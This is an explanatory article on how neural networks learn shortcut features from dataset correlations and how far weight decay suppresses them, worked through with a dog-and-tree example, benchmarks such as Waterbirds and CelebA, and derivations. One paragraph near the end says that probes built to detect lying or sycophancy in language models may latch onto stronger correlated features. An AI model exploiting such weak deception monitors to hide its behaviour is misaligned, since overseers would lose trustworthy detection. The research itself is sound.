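# Shortcut features learned from dataset correlations, and whether weight decay suppresses them

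## What are shortcut features, and what is weight decay?

A shortcut is a feature of the training data that a model uses to predict the right label, even though the feature has no lasting connection with that label. A textbook example is a classifier that recognises cows by the grass under them. It does well on most photographs of cows and fails on a cow at the beach. Weight decay shrinks all of a model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, by a small fraction at every training step. Engineers routinely use it on models ranging from image classifiers to large language models, usually in the hope that the model will fit less noise. A model stores shortcuts in its weights, as it does everything it learns, which raises the question of whether shrinking the weights will remove them.

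### A dog classifier and a tree

Suppose we train a network to decide whether a photograph contains a dog. Half of the training photographs contain one, and a tree appears in 95% of the photographs with a dog and 5% of those without. The label y is +1 for a dog and −1 for no dog. We represent each photograph by two numbers, x_dog and x_tree, which are +1 if the dog's shape or the tree, respectively, is visible and −1 if not. The product y · x_tree is then +1 in 95% of cases and −1 in 5%, so its average is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. Because y and x_tree are each split evenly between +1 and −1, this average is also their correlation.

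A feature is any property of the input that the network can compute from the pixels. The dog's shape is a core feature: it determines the label, and it will go on doing so in new photographs. The tree is a spurious feature, meaning that it goes with the label in the training data without determining it. It becomes a shortcut only if the trained model uses it. (The vocabulary varies. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, list shortcuts, dataset bias, group robustness and simplicity bias among the names under which researchers have studied much the same problem.)

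Models can rely on the tree to different degrees. Suppose a model's output is 0.6 · x_dog + 0.3 · x_tree, and it answers "dog" when the output is above zero. Adding a tree to a photograph and changing nothing else moves x_tree from −1 to 1, which raises the output by 0.6. We call that change the model's reliance on the tree. This reliance can go unnoticed for a long time, because the model still classifies a clearly visible dog correctly when there is no tree, with an output of 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. But if fog half hides the dog, so that x_dog is 0.2 instead of 1, the output falls to 0.12 − 0.3 = −0.18 and the model gets the answer wrong.

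Training adjusts the weights to lower the training loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the labels, averaged over the training examples. With squared error, a model that outputs 0 for every photograph has a loss of 1. A model that outputs x_tree is exactly right on 95% of the photographs and off by 2 on the rest, so its loss is 0.05 × 4 = 0.2. Training learns to use the tree because doing so lowers the loss.

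Whether anyone notices the shortcut depends on the test data. Researchers usually test on a random sample of the collected photographs that they kept out of training. Trees and dogs are correlated in this sample just as they are in the training data, so the tree-only model scores 95%. It scores 50% on photographs where trees and dogs occur independently, and zero where the correlation is fully reversed. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a three-layer network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with this arrangement but did no better than chance on images without it, because it had learned location rather than shape.

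Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, used the same coding as the dog example, attaching a two-valued "background" number to images of handwritten digits. They strengthened its correlation with the label step by step in training, then reversed it completely at test time. The stronger the training correlation, the lower the test accuracy of their linear classifier, even though the digits alone were enough to separate the training data.

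### Coincidence in the sample, bias in the source

The tree can end up beside the dog in two quite different ways, and it matters a good deal which one it was.

Suppose first that trees have nothing to do with dogs, but that the training set holds only 20 photographs. An irrelevant yes-or-no property agrees with the label about half the time, and the chance that it agrees in at least 17 of the 20 photographs is roughly 0.13%. But a network can compute many properties, and among 1,000 independent irrelevant ones, about one will match that well by luck. More data from the same source removes this sampling coincidence. With 200 photographs, the chance of an equally good match (170 or more) is negligible.

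Now suppose that the photographs come from a dog-walking club that meets in a wood. The trees appear because of where the members take pictures, so collecting more of these photographs would only give a more precise estimate of the correlation of 0.9. This is a source bias. Geirhos and colleagues point out that such opportunities for shortcuts remain even when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude. They also describe a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, in part by a metal token on the scan. Combined with how common pneumonia was at each hospital, this gave reasonably good predictions with little learning about pneumonia. More scans from those hospitals would also have contained the tokens.

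Testing a model on held-out photographs distinguishes overfitting from reliance on a source bias. A model that relies on a lucky match in 20 photographs has overfitted, and it scores badly on the next 20 because the match does not recur. A source bias does recur, so a model that relies on it passes the test. Memorising is an extreme form of overfitting, in which the model fits a training example through details peculiar to it, such as a scratch on the lens, that don't help with any other photograph.

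### Groups and worst-group accuracy

A model can have high average accuracy while failing on every dog without a tree, so researchers split the data into groups by label and spurious feature. A thousand photographs from the running example contain 475 dogs with a tree, 475 scenes with neither, 25 dogs without a tree and 25 trees without a dog. The first two are the majority groups, where tree and label agree. The last two are the minority groups, and every photograph in them is a counterexample, meaning that the presence or absence of a tree suggests the wrong label. Without counterexamples, the tree would be a perfectly predictive shortcut. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. The tree-only model has a worst-group accuracy of 0% and an average accuracy of 95%.

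Two image benchmarks dominate this research. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both, so that there are enough of the rare combinations to measure. Their second benchmark, CelebA, uses celebrity portraits. The task is to classify whether the person is blond, and gender is the spurious feature. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) give the training counts in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*.

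| Benchmark | Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird on land | 3,498 | 73% |
| Waterbirds | landbird on water | 184 | 4% |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on land | 56 | 1% |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22% |
| CelebA | non-blond woman | 71,629 | 44% |
| CelebA | non-blond man | 66,874 | 41% |
| CelebA | blond woman | 22,880 | 14% |
| CelebA | blond man | 1,387 | 1% |

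Waterbirds is close to the dog example. Its correlation is about 0.87, a little under 0.9 because landbirds outnumber waterbirds. CelebA is different, although papers routinely report the two side by side. Women make up 94% of the blond people, but the non-blond people divide almost evenly, and the correlation over the whole set is only about 0.31. Being male is strong evidence against blond hair, while being female is weak evidence either way. Only blond men are rare. Non-blond women formally count as a minority group because their gender and hair color go against the correlation, but they are the largest group.

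Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on both datasets in the ordinary way. Average test accuracy was 97.3% on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA, but worst-group accuracy was 60.0% and 41.1%. On the training images, the same networks were at least 99.9% accurate even in their worst group. The Waterbirds network had therefore fitted the 56 training images of waterbirds on land, but it often misclassified new ones. In a follow-up, *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) call this "memorizing" the minority examples.

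### A case from the clinic

Unlike mistakes on the artificial Waterbirds dataset, mistakes on chest X-rays can harm patients. Doctors commonly treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, by inserting a tube called a chest drain, which shows up on later X-rays. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. The team then labelled the drains in the pneumothorax test cases and found that 80% of the cases had one.

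They scored the network by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one (0.5 is guessing). The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain, and 0.77 for patients without one. The score for patients without a drain is the one that matters, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill and a treated one is usually benign. This is a clear example of source bias. Hospitals keep X-raying patients after treating them, so a bigger archive contains more X-rays with drains.

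The gap is an imperfect measure of reliance on the drain, because nobody removed the drain from an image while leaving the rest unchanged, and patients with drains may differ from the others in ways that make their disease easier to see. The size of the gap also varies between models. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on top of a medical image-and-text model and got 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, though they also found drains in three of five images that their automatic labels had marked as drain-free. Oakden-Rayner, Jones and colleagues tested a network trained on a much broader list of findings and saw no meaningful loss of performance in any of the patient subgroups they checked. The drain is still a standard test case, and *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*,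 a 2026 paper, uses training sets in which 75% of the pneumothorax cases have one.

### Weight decay

Write w for the list of all the model's weights and L(w) for the training loss. The weight norm ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. An L2 penalty adds a multiple of the squared norm to the loss, so that training minimises

L(w) + λ‖w‖²

where λ, the decay strength, sets how heavily large weights count. Many different weight settings may fit the training data equally well, and the one among them with the smallest norm is the minimum-norm solution.

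Plain gradient descent moves the weights a short distance against the slope of whatever it is minimising. The slope of the penalty is 2λw, so with a learning rate (step size) η the update is

w ← w − η(∇L(w) + 2λw) = (1 − 2ηλ)w − η∇L(w)

The rule is called weight decay because each step first shrinks every weight by the same factor, then adjusts it to reduce the loss. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the factor is 0.998, so a weight of 2 that has no effect on the loss becomes 1.996 and keeps shrinking towards zero. A weight can settle at a nonzero value only where the loss's push away from zero exactly balances the decay. The rule has no term for where a correlation came from or whether it will last.

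Many papers write the penalty as (λ/2)‖w‖², which makes the factor 1 − ηλ. *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) uses this form, so its λ is twice the λ used here for the same amount of shrinkage.

For plain gradient descent, the penalty and the shrinking are the same thing. They differ with momentum, which carries part of earlier steps forward, as *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) notes, and they differ more with Adam, one of the most widely used training algorithms. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient (m) and squared gradient (v), and divides the step by the square root of v. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) points out that if the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the pull towards zero as well. If two weights are the same size, but one has typical gradients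 of 10 and the other 0.1, the first is pulled towards zero a hundredth as strongly as the second, as long as the penalty is small beside those gradients.

Their remedy, AdamW, computes m and v from the training loss alone and applies the shrinking separately:

w ← w − η · m/(√v + ε) − ηλw

ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and m and v include Adam's usual correction for the first few steps. Every weight now shrinks at the same relative rate, whatever its gradients. PyTorch's widely used implementation (*Source code for torch.optim.adamw*) takes this form, and its default settings (η = 0.001, λ = 0.01) remove one part in 100,000 of each weight per step. For language models, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives λ = 0.1 as typical.

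The distinction matters for theory because most mathematical arguments about weight decay assume the plain squared norm, which AdamW does not minimise. Loshchilov and Hutter analysed a simplified case in which the divisor for each weight stays fixed. In that case, decoupled decay amounts to a penalty that scales each squared weight in proportion to its divisor. Weights with large gradients are therefore penalised more than under the plain squared norm, so a conclusion about which features incur a small penalty under gradient descent need not hold for AdamW.

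The weight norm may also be the wrong quantity to study in deep networks. D'Angelo and colleagues trained image networks with weight decay at different learning rates and got the same weight norm and training loss, but different test errors. They conclude that weight decay helps by changing the course of training, and that it is never useful as an explicit penalty on complexity. That is a strong claim, and their experiments concern ordinary test error, not shortcuts. Still, their results are a reason to treat calculations with the squared norm as exact for small linear models and as a hypothesis for anything larger.

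## Why does training learn a feature that merely accompanies the label?

Gradient descent changes a feature's weight according to how well the feature correlates with the labels. If most of the dog images contain a tree, the tree feature correlates well with the label "dog", and that alone is enough to increase its weight in the first step.

### The first steps

The dog classifier from the earlier example outputs w_dog · x_dog + w_tree · x_tree, and both weights start at zero. The tree agrees with the label in a fraction p = 0.95 of the photographs. The value of x_tree is +B or −B, where B measures how strongly the tree registers in the input (B was 1 in the earlier example). Nagarajan and colleagues study data of this form with the exponential loss, e^(−y · output), which is large for confident wrong answers and behaves much like the logistic loss, or cross-entropy, the usual choice for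 classifiers.

Each step adds to a weight the learning rate times the average, over all examples, of

y · x · e^(−y · output)

where x is the feature that the weight multiplies. At the start every output is 0, so the last factor is 1 for every photograph. The push on w_tree is then the average of y · x_tree:

pB − (1 − p)B = (2p − 1)B

With B = 1, this is the correlation of 0.9, while the push on w_dog is 1. After one step with a learning rate of 0.1, the weights are 0.1 for the dog and 0.09 for the tree, so the reliance on the tree is already 0.18. The formula includes how often the tree agrees with the label and how large the tree is, but not whether trees have anything to do with being a dog.

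A feature's size counts twice, because it scales the update to the weight and the output then multiplies that weight by the feature again. After one step, the tree contributes (2p − 1)B² to the output per unit of learning rate, and the dog contributes 1. With p = 0.95 and B = 2, the tree contributes 3.6, so the less reliable feature already dominates.

### Why the shortcut fades so slowly

Later steps could in principle undo this, since the dog's shape alone separates the training data perfectly. Given unlimited time, gradient descent on such data turns the weights towards the max-margin classifier, the minimum-norm solution that gives every example a margin (y · output) of at least 1. With B = 1, this condition is w_dog + w_tree ≥ 1 for the majority groups and w_dog − w_tree ≥ 1 for the minority groups. The smallest weights that satisfy both are w_dog = 1 and w_tree = 0. This holds for any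 p below 1, because the conditions do not depend on the number of photographs in each group.

It does enter the gradient, though. For very small steps, Nagarajan and colleagues solve the whole course of training exactly. With t as the number of steps times the learning rate,

w_dog + w_tree = ln(1 + 2pt)

w_dog − w_tree = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)

The first line is the margin on the majority groups and the second is the margin on the minority groups. Putting in numbers gives the following.

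| t | w_dog (p = 0.95) | w_tree (p = 0.95) | w_tree / w_dog (p = 0.95) | w_tree / w_dog (p = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 1.84 | 1.15 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 3.83 | 1.43 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 6.08 | 1.47 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.99 | 1.47 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The weight on the tree never falls, but climbs towards ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), about 1.47. The tree loses influence only because the weight on the dog keeps growing, like ln t. The model classifies every clear photograph correctly throughout, but it gets the dog in the fog (x_dog = 0.2, no tree) wrong until the ratio of the tree's weight to the dog's drops below 0.2. This happens at about t = 3,600, or 3.6 million steps with a learning rate of 0.001.

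Nagarajan and colleagues prove a more general version for linear classifiers. The ratio of the shortcut's contribution to the core feature's shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, multiplied by a factor that is zero at p = 0.5 and rises with p. The proof assumes that the core feature determines every label and has the same distribution in the majority and minority groups, and that the shortcut feature takes only two values. Real data are usually harder, which makes it more striking that the classifier still uses the shortcut under these conditions.

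The fading depends on w_dog growing without limit, which weight decay prevents. If we add a penalty with λ = 0.01 to this loss, the weights settle at a ratio of about 0.43, roughly the ratio that training reaches without the penalty by t = 50.

To test whether neural networks behave the same way, Nagarajan and colleagues built a control set from two copies of each image, one with a spurious feature that agreed with the label and one with a feature that did not. In a second set, they duplicated the agreeing copies until these outnumbered the others 10 to 1. Duplicates add no new points, so they would not change a classifier that depended only on where the points lie. But networks trained on the duplicated set performed worse than those trained on the control set when the spurious feature changed at test time. This happened with a fully connected network on handwritten digits, which had an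 extra channel whose pixels were all on or all off, and with a ResNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a coloured line added. Nagarajan and colleagues call the imbalance of counts a statistical skew, to distinguish it from a geometric skew, in which using the shortcut allows a smaller weight norm.

### Large and simple features win

The dog classifier receives x_dog and x_tree directly as numbers, but a real network has to compute them from pixels, and some features are much easier to compute than others. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily the network can extract and use it.

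They generated data from two hidden numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. The sign of the core number matched the label 90% of the time, and they set the shortcut's rate at or below that. They stretched each number along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional input, and the stretching factor corresponds to B. Because the core feature is imperfect, some use of the shortcut is sensible. They therefore compared each trained network with the statistically optimal classifier and counted as bias only the network's additional reliance on the shortcut.

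When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the larger one. When the size difference was large enough, they relied more on the shortcut even if it was less predictive. In one setting, the shortcut was right 85% of the time and 64 times as large as the other feature, and the bias towards it grew with the number of layers. In images of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, a ResNet-18 also relied more on the shape that covered more pixels, even when its colour was less predictive.

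Linear models showed little of this bias. This is consistent with the B² above, which describes the first step of training. A linear model that trains for long enough can make up for a large feature with a small weight, so its final output need not depend on the feature's scale. A weight penalty does favour the larger feature, because the smaller weight is penalised less. Networks with ReLU units, which pass positive signals and block negative ones, kept the bias after training. Hermann and colleagues also prove a version of this contrast for very wide two-layer networks, using an approximation to the ReLU network and assuming tightly clustered data. In their theorem, when features are equally predictive, the ReLU network always leans towards the more available one. However, the difference in sensitivity first appears in a ninth derivative, so the theorem is better evidence for the direction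 of the bias than for its size.

Networks trained on Waterbirds may rely on the background because it is large. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on versions of the dataset in which the bird indicated the label 99% of the time, and varied how reliably the background did. The networks relied on the background more than its ability to predict the label justified. Enlarging the bird, deleting patches of background or removing the background's colour all raised accuracy on images where the background indicated the wrong label.

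A feature can also be easy to learn because it is simple. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a classifier needs to use that feature alone. In one of their datasets, a single cut separates the classes along one coordinate, while the classes alternate in five bands along several others. Each of these features predicts the label perfectly, but the trained networks used only the simplest one, and changing the others had no effect on their predictions.

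The networks could use the banded features. With the simple feature removed, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy using the features that remained. Adding more banded features did not make networks rely less on the simple one. Given pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph, four standard image networks similarly relied on the digit alone. So a network's ignoring a feature is poor evidence that it could not have learned it.

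### A feature learned early slows down the rest

Cross-entropy loss is part of the reason the network doesn't simply add the dog later, once it has learned the tree. Each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to the probability that the model still gives to the wrong label. That probability is 0.5 for an untrained model, but only 0.047 once the tree alone has raised the example's margin to 3.

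In the running example, the 950 majority examples would then contribute 950 × 0.047, or about 45, to the pull on w_dog. The 50 counterexamples have a margin of −3 and contribute about 48. The total is about 93, compared with 500 at the start. Learning the tree has removed about four fifths of the pull towards the dog, and the counterexamples, which are 5% of the photographs, account for just over half of what remains.

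Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) formally define this effect in *Gradient Starvation*. One feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens when two features of unequal strength are slightly coupled, meaning that the same examples carry both. The proof covers two classes and a linearised network, one so wide that its output changes almost linearly with its weights. "Features" here are mathematical directions in the network's response to the data, which do not necessarily correspond to separate objects such as the tree and the dog.

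The theorem is especially relevant here because the loss already includes an L2 penalty on the weights. Starvation is therefore a property of the solution that training with weight decay reaches, at least while the penalty is weak compared with the strength of the features, as the derivation assumes.

Their small experiment supports this. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 500 hidden units on two interlocking crescents of points. When the crescents overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After a small shift, a straight line could just separate the classes, and the network relied almost entirely on the horizontal coordinate. Adding weight decay did not restore the curved boundary. Neither did longer training, dropout (switching off random units during training), batch normalisation (rescaling the signals between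 layers) or the Adam optimiser. This is a single toy dataset, and the paper's text does not give the strength of the weight decay, so the result does not rule out an effect at other strengths.

A proposed remedy is to penalise the network's squared outputs instead of its squared weights. This discourages high confidence, so training does not keep raising the network's confidence on examples that the shortcut already classifies correctly. On CelebA, a variant of this penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 40% to 83%, though four extra settings were tuned for worst-group accuracy to achieve this. In a test with coloured digits, the network trained with the output penalty still learned the colours, but it also learned the shapes and followed them when the two conflicted.

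A linearised network can only reweight responses it had before training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a two-layer ReLU network that has to build its features during training. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, a rule called exclusive-or (XOR). Neither number alone predicts the label, so the network has to combine them. The third number is the shortcut. It matches the label with probability p, and the network needs only a single weight to use it. The remaining numbers are noise.

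The analysis follows the size of both features inside each hidden neuron:

1. In a very short opening phase, each neuron's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as the neuron's weight in the output layer. From then on, each reinforces the other.
2. The shortcut grows exponentially. The XOR feature also grows, but the constant part of its push is smaller by a factor of roughly √d. With 10,000 inputs, that is a factor of about 100.
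3. The majority examples reach a large margin and their gradients shrink. The shortcut slows down but continues to grow, while the growth of the XOR feature becomes exponentially small.

The theorem states that as d increases, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority groups and 0% on the minority groups, even with enough examples that the network would have learned XOR if there were no shortcut. It assumes fresh examples at every step, small initial weights and large batches. The most restrictive assumption is that the share of counterexamples, 1 − p, shrinks faster than 1/log d. The theorem covers only training without weight decay, so it doesn't establish whether adding weight decay would change which feature the network learns.

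The restriction on counterexamples comes from how the shortcut grows near the end of training. Its growth rate is proportional to p minus the probability that the model gives to the right label on majority examples. Growth stops when that probability reaches p, at a margin of ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 2.94 for p = 0.95. If p stays fixed, the shortcut can overshoot this level and then shrink back, which lets the XOR feature grow.

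LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated a network with 100 inputs and 10 neurons. With enough counterexamples, several neurons learned the XOR feature at around step 500. Other neurons carried the shortcut, which the network never fully lost. For an idealised single neuron, they calculate that the XOR feature grows at a rate of 2p(1 − p) · ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of examples that are not counterexamples. The rate is 0.28 when 5% of the examples are counterexamples and 0.09 when 1% are. There is still no full proof for fixed p.

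### What remains when training is finished

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) argue in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that changing the loss is not enough to avoid shortcuts, even though starvation depends on the shape of cross-entropy. They use the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. The kernel's eigenfunctions are patterns across the data that a very wide network learns independently of one another when it trains on squared error. The error along each pattern decays exponentially, and it decays faster for patterns with larger eigenvalues.

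Lim and colleagues work out these patterns for a linear network on data that form Gaussian clusters, which are round clouds of points. A pattern's eigenvalue increases with the share of the data in the clusters the pattern points towards. If most examples carry the shortcut, the network first learns the patterns that follow those examples. This explains why it learns shortcuts quickly, but that need not matter if it eventually learns the slower patterns equally well.

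Their second result is that the slower patterns do not fully catch up if the clusters have some width. We can apply their formula to the dog example by replacing the four exact points with four clouds of variance S in each direction. The linear model with the lowest squared error then has the weights

w_dog = p/(S + 2p) + (1 − p)/(S + 2(1 − p))

w_tree = p/(S + 2p) − (1 − p)/(S + 2(1 − p))

With S = 0, the weights on x_dog and x_tree are 1 and 0. With S = 0.1 and p = 0.95, they are 0.725 and 0.225. This is the best linear fit, so longer training will not improve it. When x_dog is a little noisy, x_tree carries some extra information about the label, and using it reduces the squared error.

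The same formula applies to weight decay, because adding random noise of variance S to every input raises the expected squared error of a linear model by exactly S‖w‖², which is an L2 penalty with λ = S. Weight decay of strength 0.1 on the four exact points would therefore give the same weights, 0.725 and 0.225, and make the model rely on the tree, which the best unpenalised fit does not do.

Lim and colleagues also find that as the output penalty from the starvation work becomes very strong, the balance between features under cross-entropy approaches the balance under squared error, which still favours the majority clusters. They conclude that the drive towards large margins is only one cause of shortcut learning. The argument is convincing for the linear model they analyse. It does not contradict the gains on CelebA, which came from a moderate, carefully tuned penalty on a deep network.

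The evidence for deep networks is less direct. Lim and colleagues measured how closely different labellings of the images matched the top patterns of a pretrained ResNet-18's kernel. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the shortcut labelling matched better than the true one. But they had chosen the shortcut labelling based on the network's predictions on test images, so some agreement was to be expected. They ran a cleaner check on handwritten digits with a small patch in the corner. As they enlarged the patch from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels, the shortcut matched the top patterns more closely.

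Language models also favor some features over others when both fit the labels equally well. Suppose a classifier's training texts are all either Spanish code or English prose, so that either language or type of text could explain the labels. A language model fine-tuned on them tends to sort new texts by language, and so puts Spanish prose in the same class as Spanish code. Each feature can be given a single number, its strength, so that the difference between two strengths predicts which feature the classifier will use. Conspicuous properties such as language are strong, while lying and sycophancy are weak, so a classifier meant to detect either of them may instead learn a stronger feature that accompanies it in the training data.

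For a linear classifier that reads a model's internal activations, a short calculation shows where the strength comes from. Let the vector **a** be the shift in activations that Spanish produces and **b** the shift that code produces, with English and prose producing the opposite shifts. The two training classes are centred on **a** + **b** and −(**a** + **b**), so a simple classifier scores new texts along the direction **a** + **b**. Spanish prose sits at **a** − **b**, and its score is

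(**a** + **b**) · (**a** − **b**) = ‖**a**‖² − ‖**b**‖²

The score favours the feature with the larger shift. If the language shift has length 3 and the other shift has length 2, the score favours language by 3² − 2² = 5. The squared length is the B² from the first gradient step, with p = 1. Fine-tuning changes the activations, so the size of the original shift predicts less reliably which feature the model will use.

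## Which features does weight decay make too costly to keep?

Under weight decay, a weight stays large only while the training loss keeps pushing it away from zero. A feature that lowers the loss on many examples gets a steady push, while the weight of one that helped on a single odd photograph gets hardly any and shrinks. This is the usual reason for expecting decay to remove accidental features, and it is largely correct for small linear models. In modern deep networks, decay mostly has a different effect, although part of the argument still holds.

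### The push and the pull

Under the penalty λ‖w‖², a weight w settles where the loss gradient balances the penalty's gradient, 2λw. With λ = 0.01, holding a weight at 0.5 takes a constant loss gradient of magnitude 0.01. If the loss gradient disappears, the weight shrinks. In AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 0.1, each step then multiplies the weight by 0.9999, so it halves in about 6,900 steps and falls to about a thousandth of its original value after 69,000. The textbook *Neural Smithing* (Reed and Marks, 1999) presents decay as a simple form of pruning, because weights that are "not essential to the solution", meaning not needed to fit the training data, fall to zero and can then be removed.

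Most features get some push, and a short calculation gives the size at which they settle. Suppose an unusual tree appears in a fraction f of the photographs, and that without it the model's output is off by 1 on each of them. The feature is 1 when the tree is there and 0 otherwise, so a weight of w reduces the error to 1 − w. With squared error, the part of the objective that depends on w is

f(1 − w)² + λw²

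Its slope is zero where f(1 − w) = λw, which gives

w = f/(f + λ)

Without weight decay, the weight w on the tree feature would be 1. With λ = 0.01, w falls to 0.001/(0.001 + 0.01), or about 0.09, if the tree appears in 1 in 1,000 photographs, but only to 0.98 if it appears in half of them.

Weight decay sorts features more sharply when the signal passes through two weights in a row, a and b, as in a two-layer network. The tree then contributes s = ab to the output. For a given s, the penalty is smallest when the two weights are equal, and it is then 2λs instead of the λs² for a single weight. The best value of s is now 1 − λ/f, or exactly zero if f is no larger than λ.

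| Photographs with the tree, per 1,000 | Kept with one weight (λ = 0.01) | Kept with two weights in a row (λ = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0% |
| 10 | 50% | 0% |
| 50 | 83% | 80% |
| 500 | 98% | 98% |

The magnitude of the feature also matters. If the tree's feature value is B instead of 1, a single penalised weight keeps a share fB²/(fB² + λ) of the signal. With B = 10, a tree that appears in 1 of 1,000 photographs keeps 91%. Weight decay therefore shrinks a feature less when it appears in more of the data or has a larger value, whether or not it is causal.

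Decay therefore has little effect on a bias that comes from the data source. The trees in the dog-walking club's photographs appear in half the dataset, so decay reduces their weight by only 2%. Decay also suppresses rare core features as much as rare accidental ones. If one photograph in 1,000 shows a breed that the model can recognise only by its unusual ears, the weight on the ears also falls by 91%.

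Weight decay also doesn't remove every coincidence in a small sample. It works against those that rest on a small share of the data, but not against those that cover most of it. For example, the irrelevant property that happened to match the label in 17 of 20 photographs has a correlation of 0.7 with the label. A linear model that uses only this property gives it a weight of 0.7 without a penalty and 0.693 with λ = 0.01.

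### A test with rare patterns

Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, tested accidental features by adding a fixed pattern to a few training images of one class in a standard image dataset, such as the zeros among handwritten digits. After training, they added the same pattern to test images and counted how often the predicted probability of that class rose by more than 0.1. Networks trained on datasets of 50,000 or 60,000 images learned the strongest pattern from one to three examples containing it. Natural features had similar effects. In each of nine trials, only ten training photographs had a particular setting, such as autumn, and all ten showed the same kind of object. These photographs made up less than 0.02% of the training data, but in five of the trials they made networks mistake other objects in that setting for that kind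 of object significantly more often.

On small pictures of clothing, weight decay of a well-chosen strength weakened the learned correlation but did not remove it completely. It raised accuracy on patterned test images, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary ones. Clipping large gradients, another common way to restrain training, did not help without lowering accuracy on ordinary images. Yang and colleagues also analysed a linear model with squared error, and they explain the benefit of weight decay as above, with the penalty suppressing features that appear in only a few training examples.

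The size of the pattern plausibly explains why some of the correlation survived when only three images in 60,000 contained the pattern. The strongest pattern gave each of an image's 784 pixels a random brightness between 0 and 1, so its squared size B² is about 784/3, or 261. With the pattern in 3 of 60,000 images, fB² is about 0.013. By the formula for a single weight, 57% of the signal survives at λ = 0.01 and 99% at λ = 0.0001. The formula is only a rough guide to a real network, because it assumes that nothing else in the image removes the error, while the shape of the digit removes most of it. But the explanation fits another of their results, that networks generally learned the random patterns more strongly than small, localised ones.

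### Krogh and Hertz's theorem

The formula f/(f + λ) is a special case of a result that is more than thirty years old. Krogh and Hertz (1991), in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, studied a linear model that learns from examples labelled by a "teacher", another linear model with weights u. They described the training inputs by a set of perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue A that measures how much the inputs vary along it. With decay, training recovers the fraction

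A/(A + λ)

of the teacher's weight along each direction. For a 0/1 feature that never appears together with the others, A plays the part of f. (They sum the errors over the examples instead of averaging them, so their λ is on a different scale.)

Their first result concerns directions in which the training inputs do not vary. The loss is flat along these directions, so without decay the weights along them keep their random initial values. Any amount of decay shrinks these weights to zero. If the decay is very weak, training ends at the minimum-norm solution, which Krogh and Hertz show is the best choice on average. They describe this as suppressing "irrelevant components" of the weights, meaning components about which the training data contain no information. The tree in the dog photographs is not irrelevant in this sense, because the data contain plenty of information about it, although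 all of that information is misleading.

The second result concerns mistakes in the labels. If the teacher's answers include random errors with variance σ², the expected error along a direction is

(λ²u² + σ²A)/(λ + A)²

where u is now the teacher's weight along that direction. The first term grows with λ, because decay also shrinks the correct weight. The second falls, because decay keeps the model from fitting the random errors. The best compromise is λ = σ²/u², whatever the value of A. The right decay strength therefore depends on how noisy the labels are and how large the true weights are. But the proof requires errors that are independent of the inputs. A correlation between trees and dogs is systematic, so the theorem gives no reason to expect decay to average it out.

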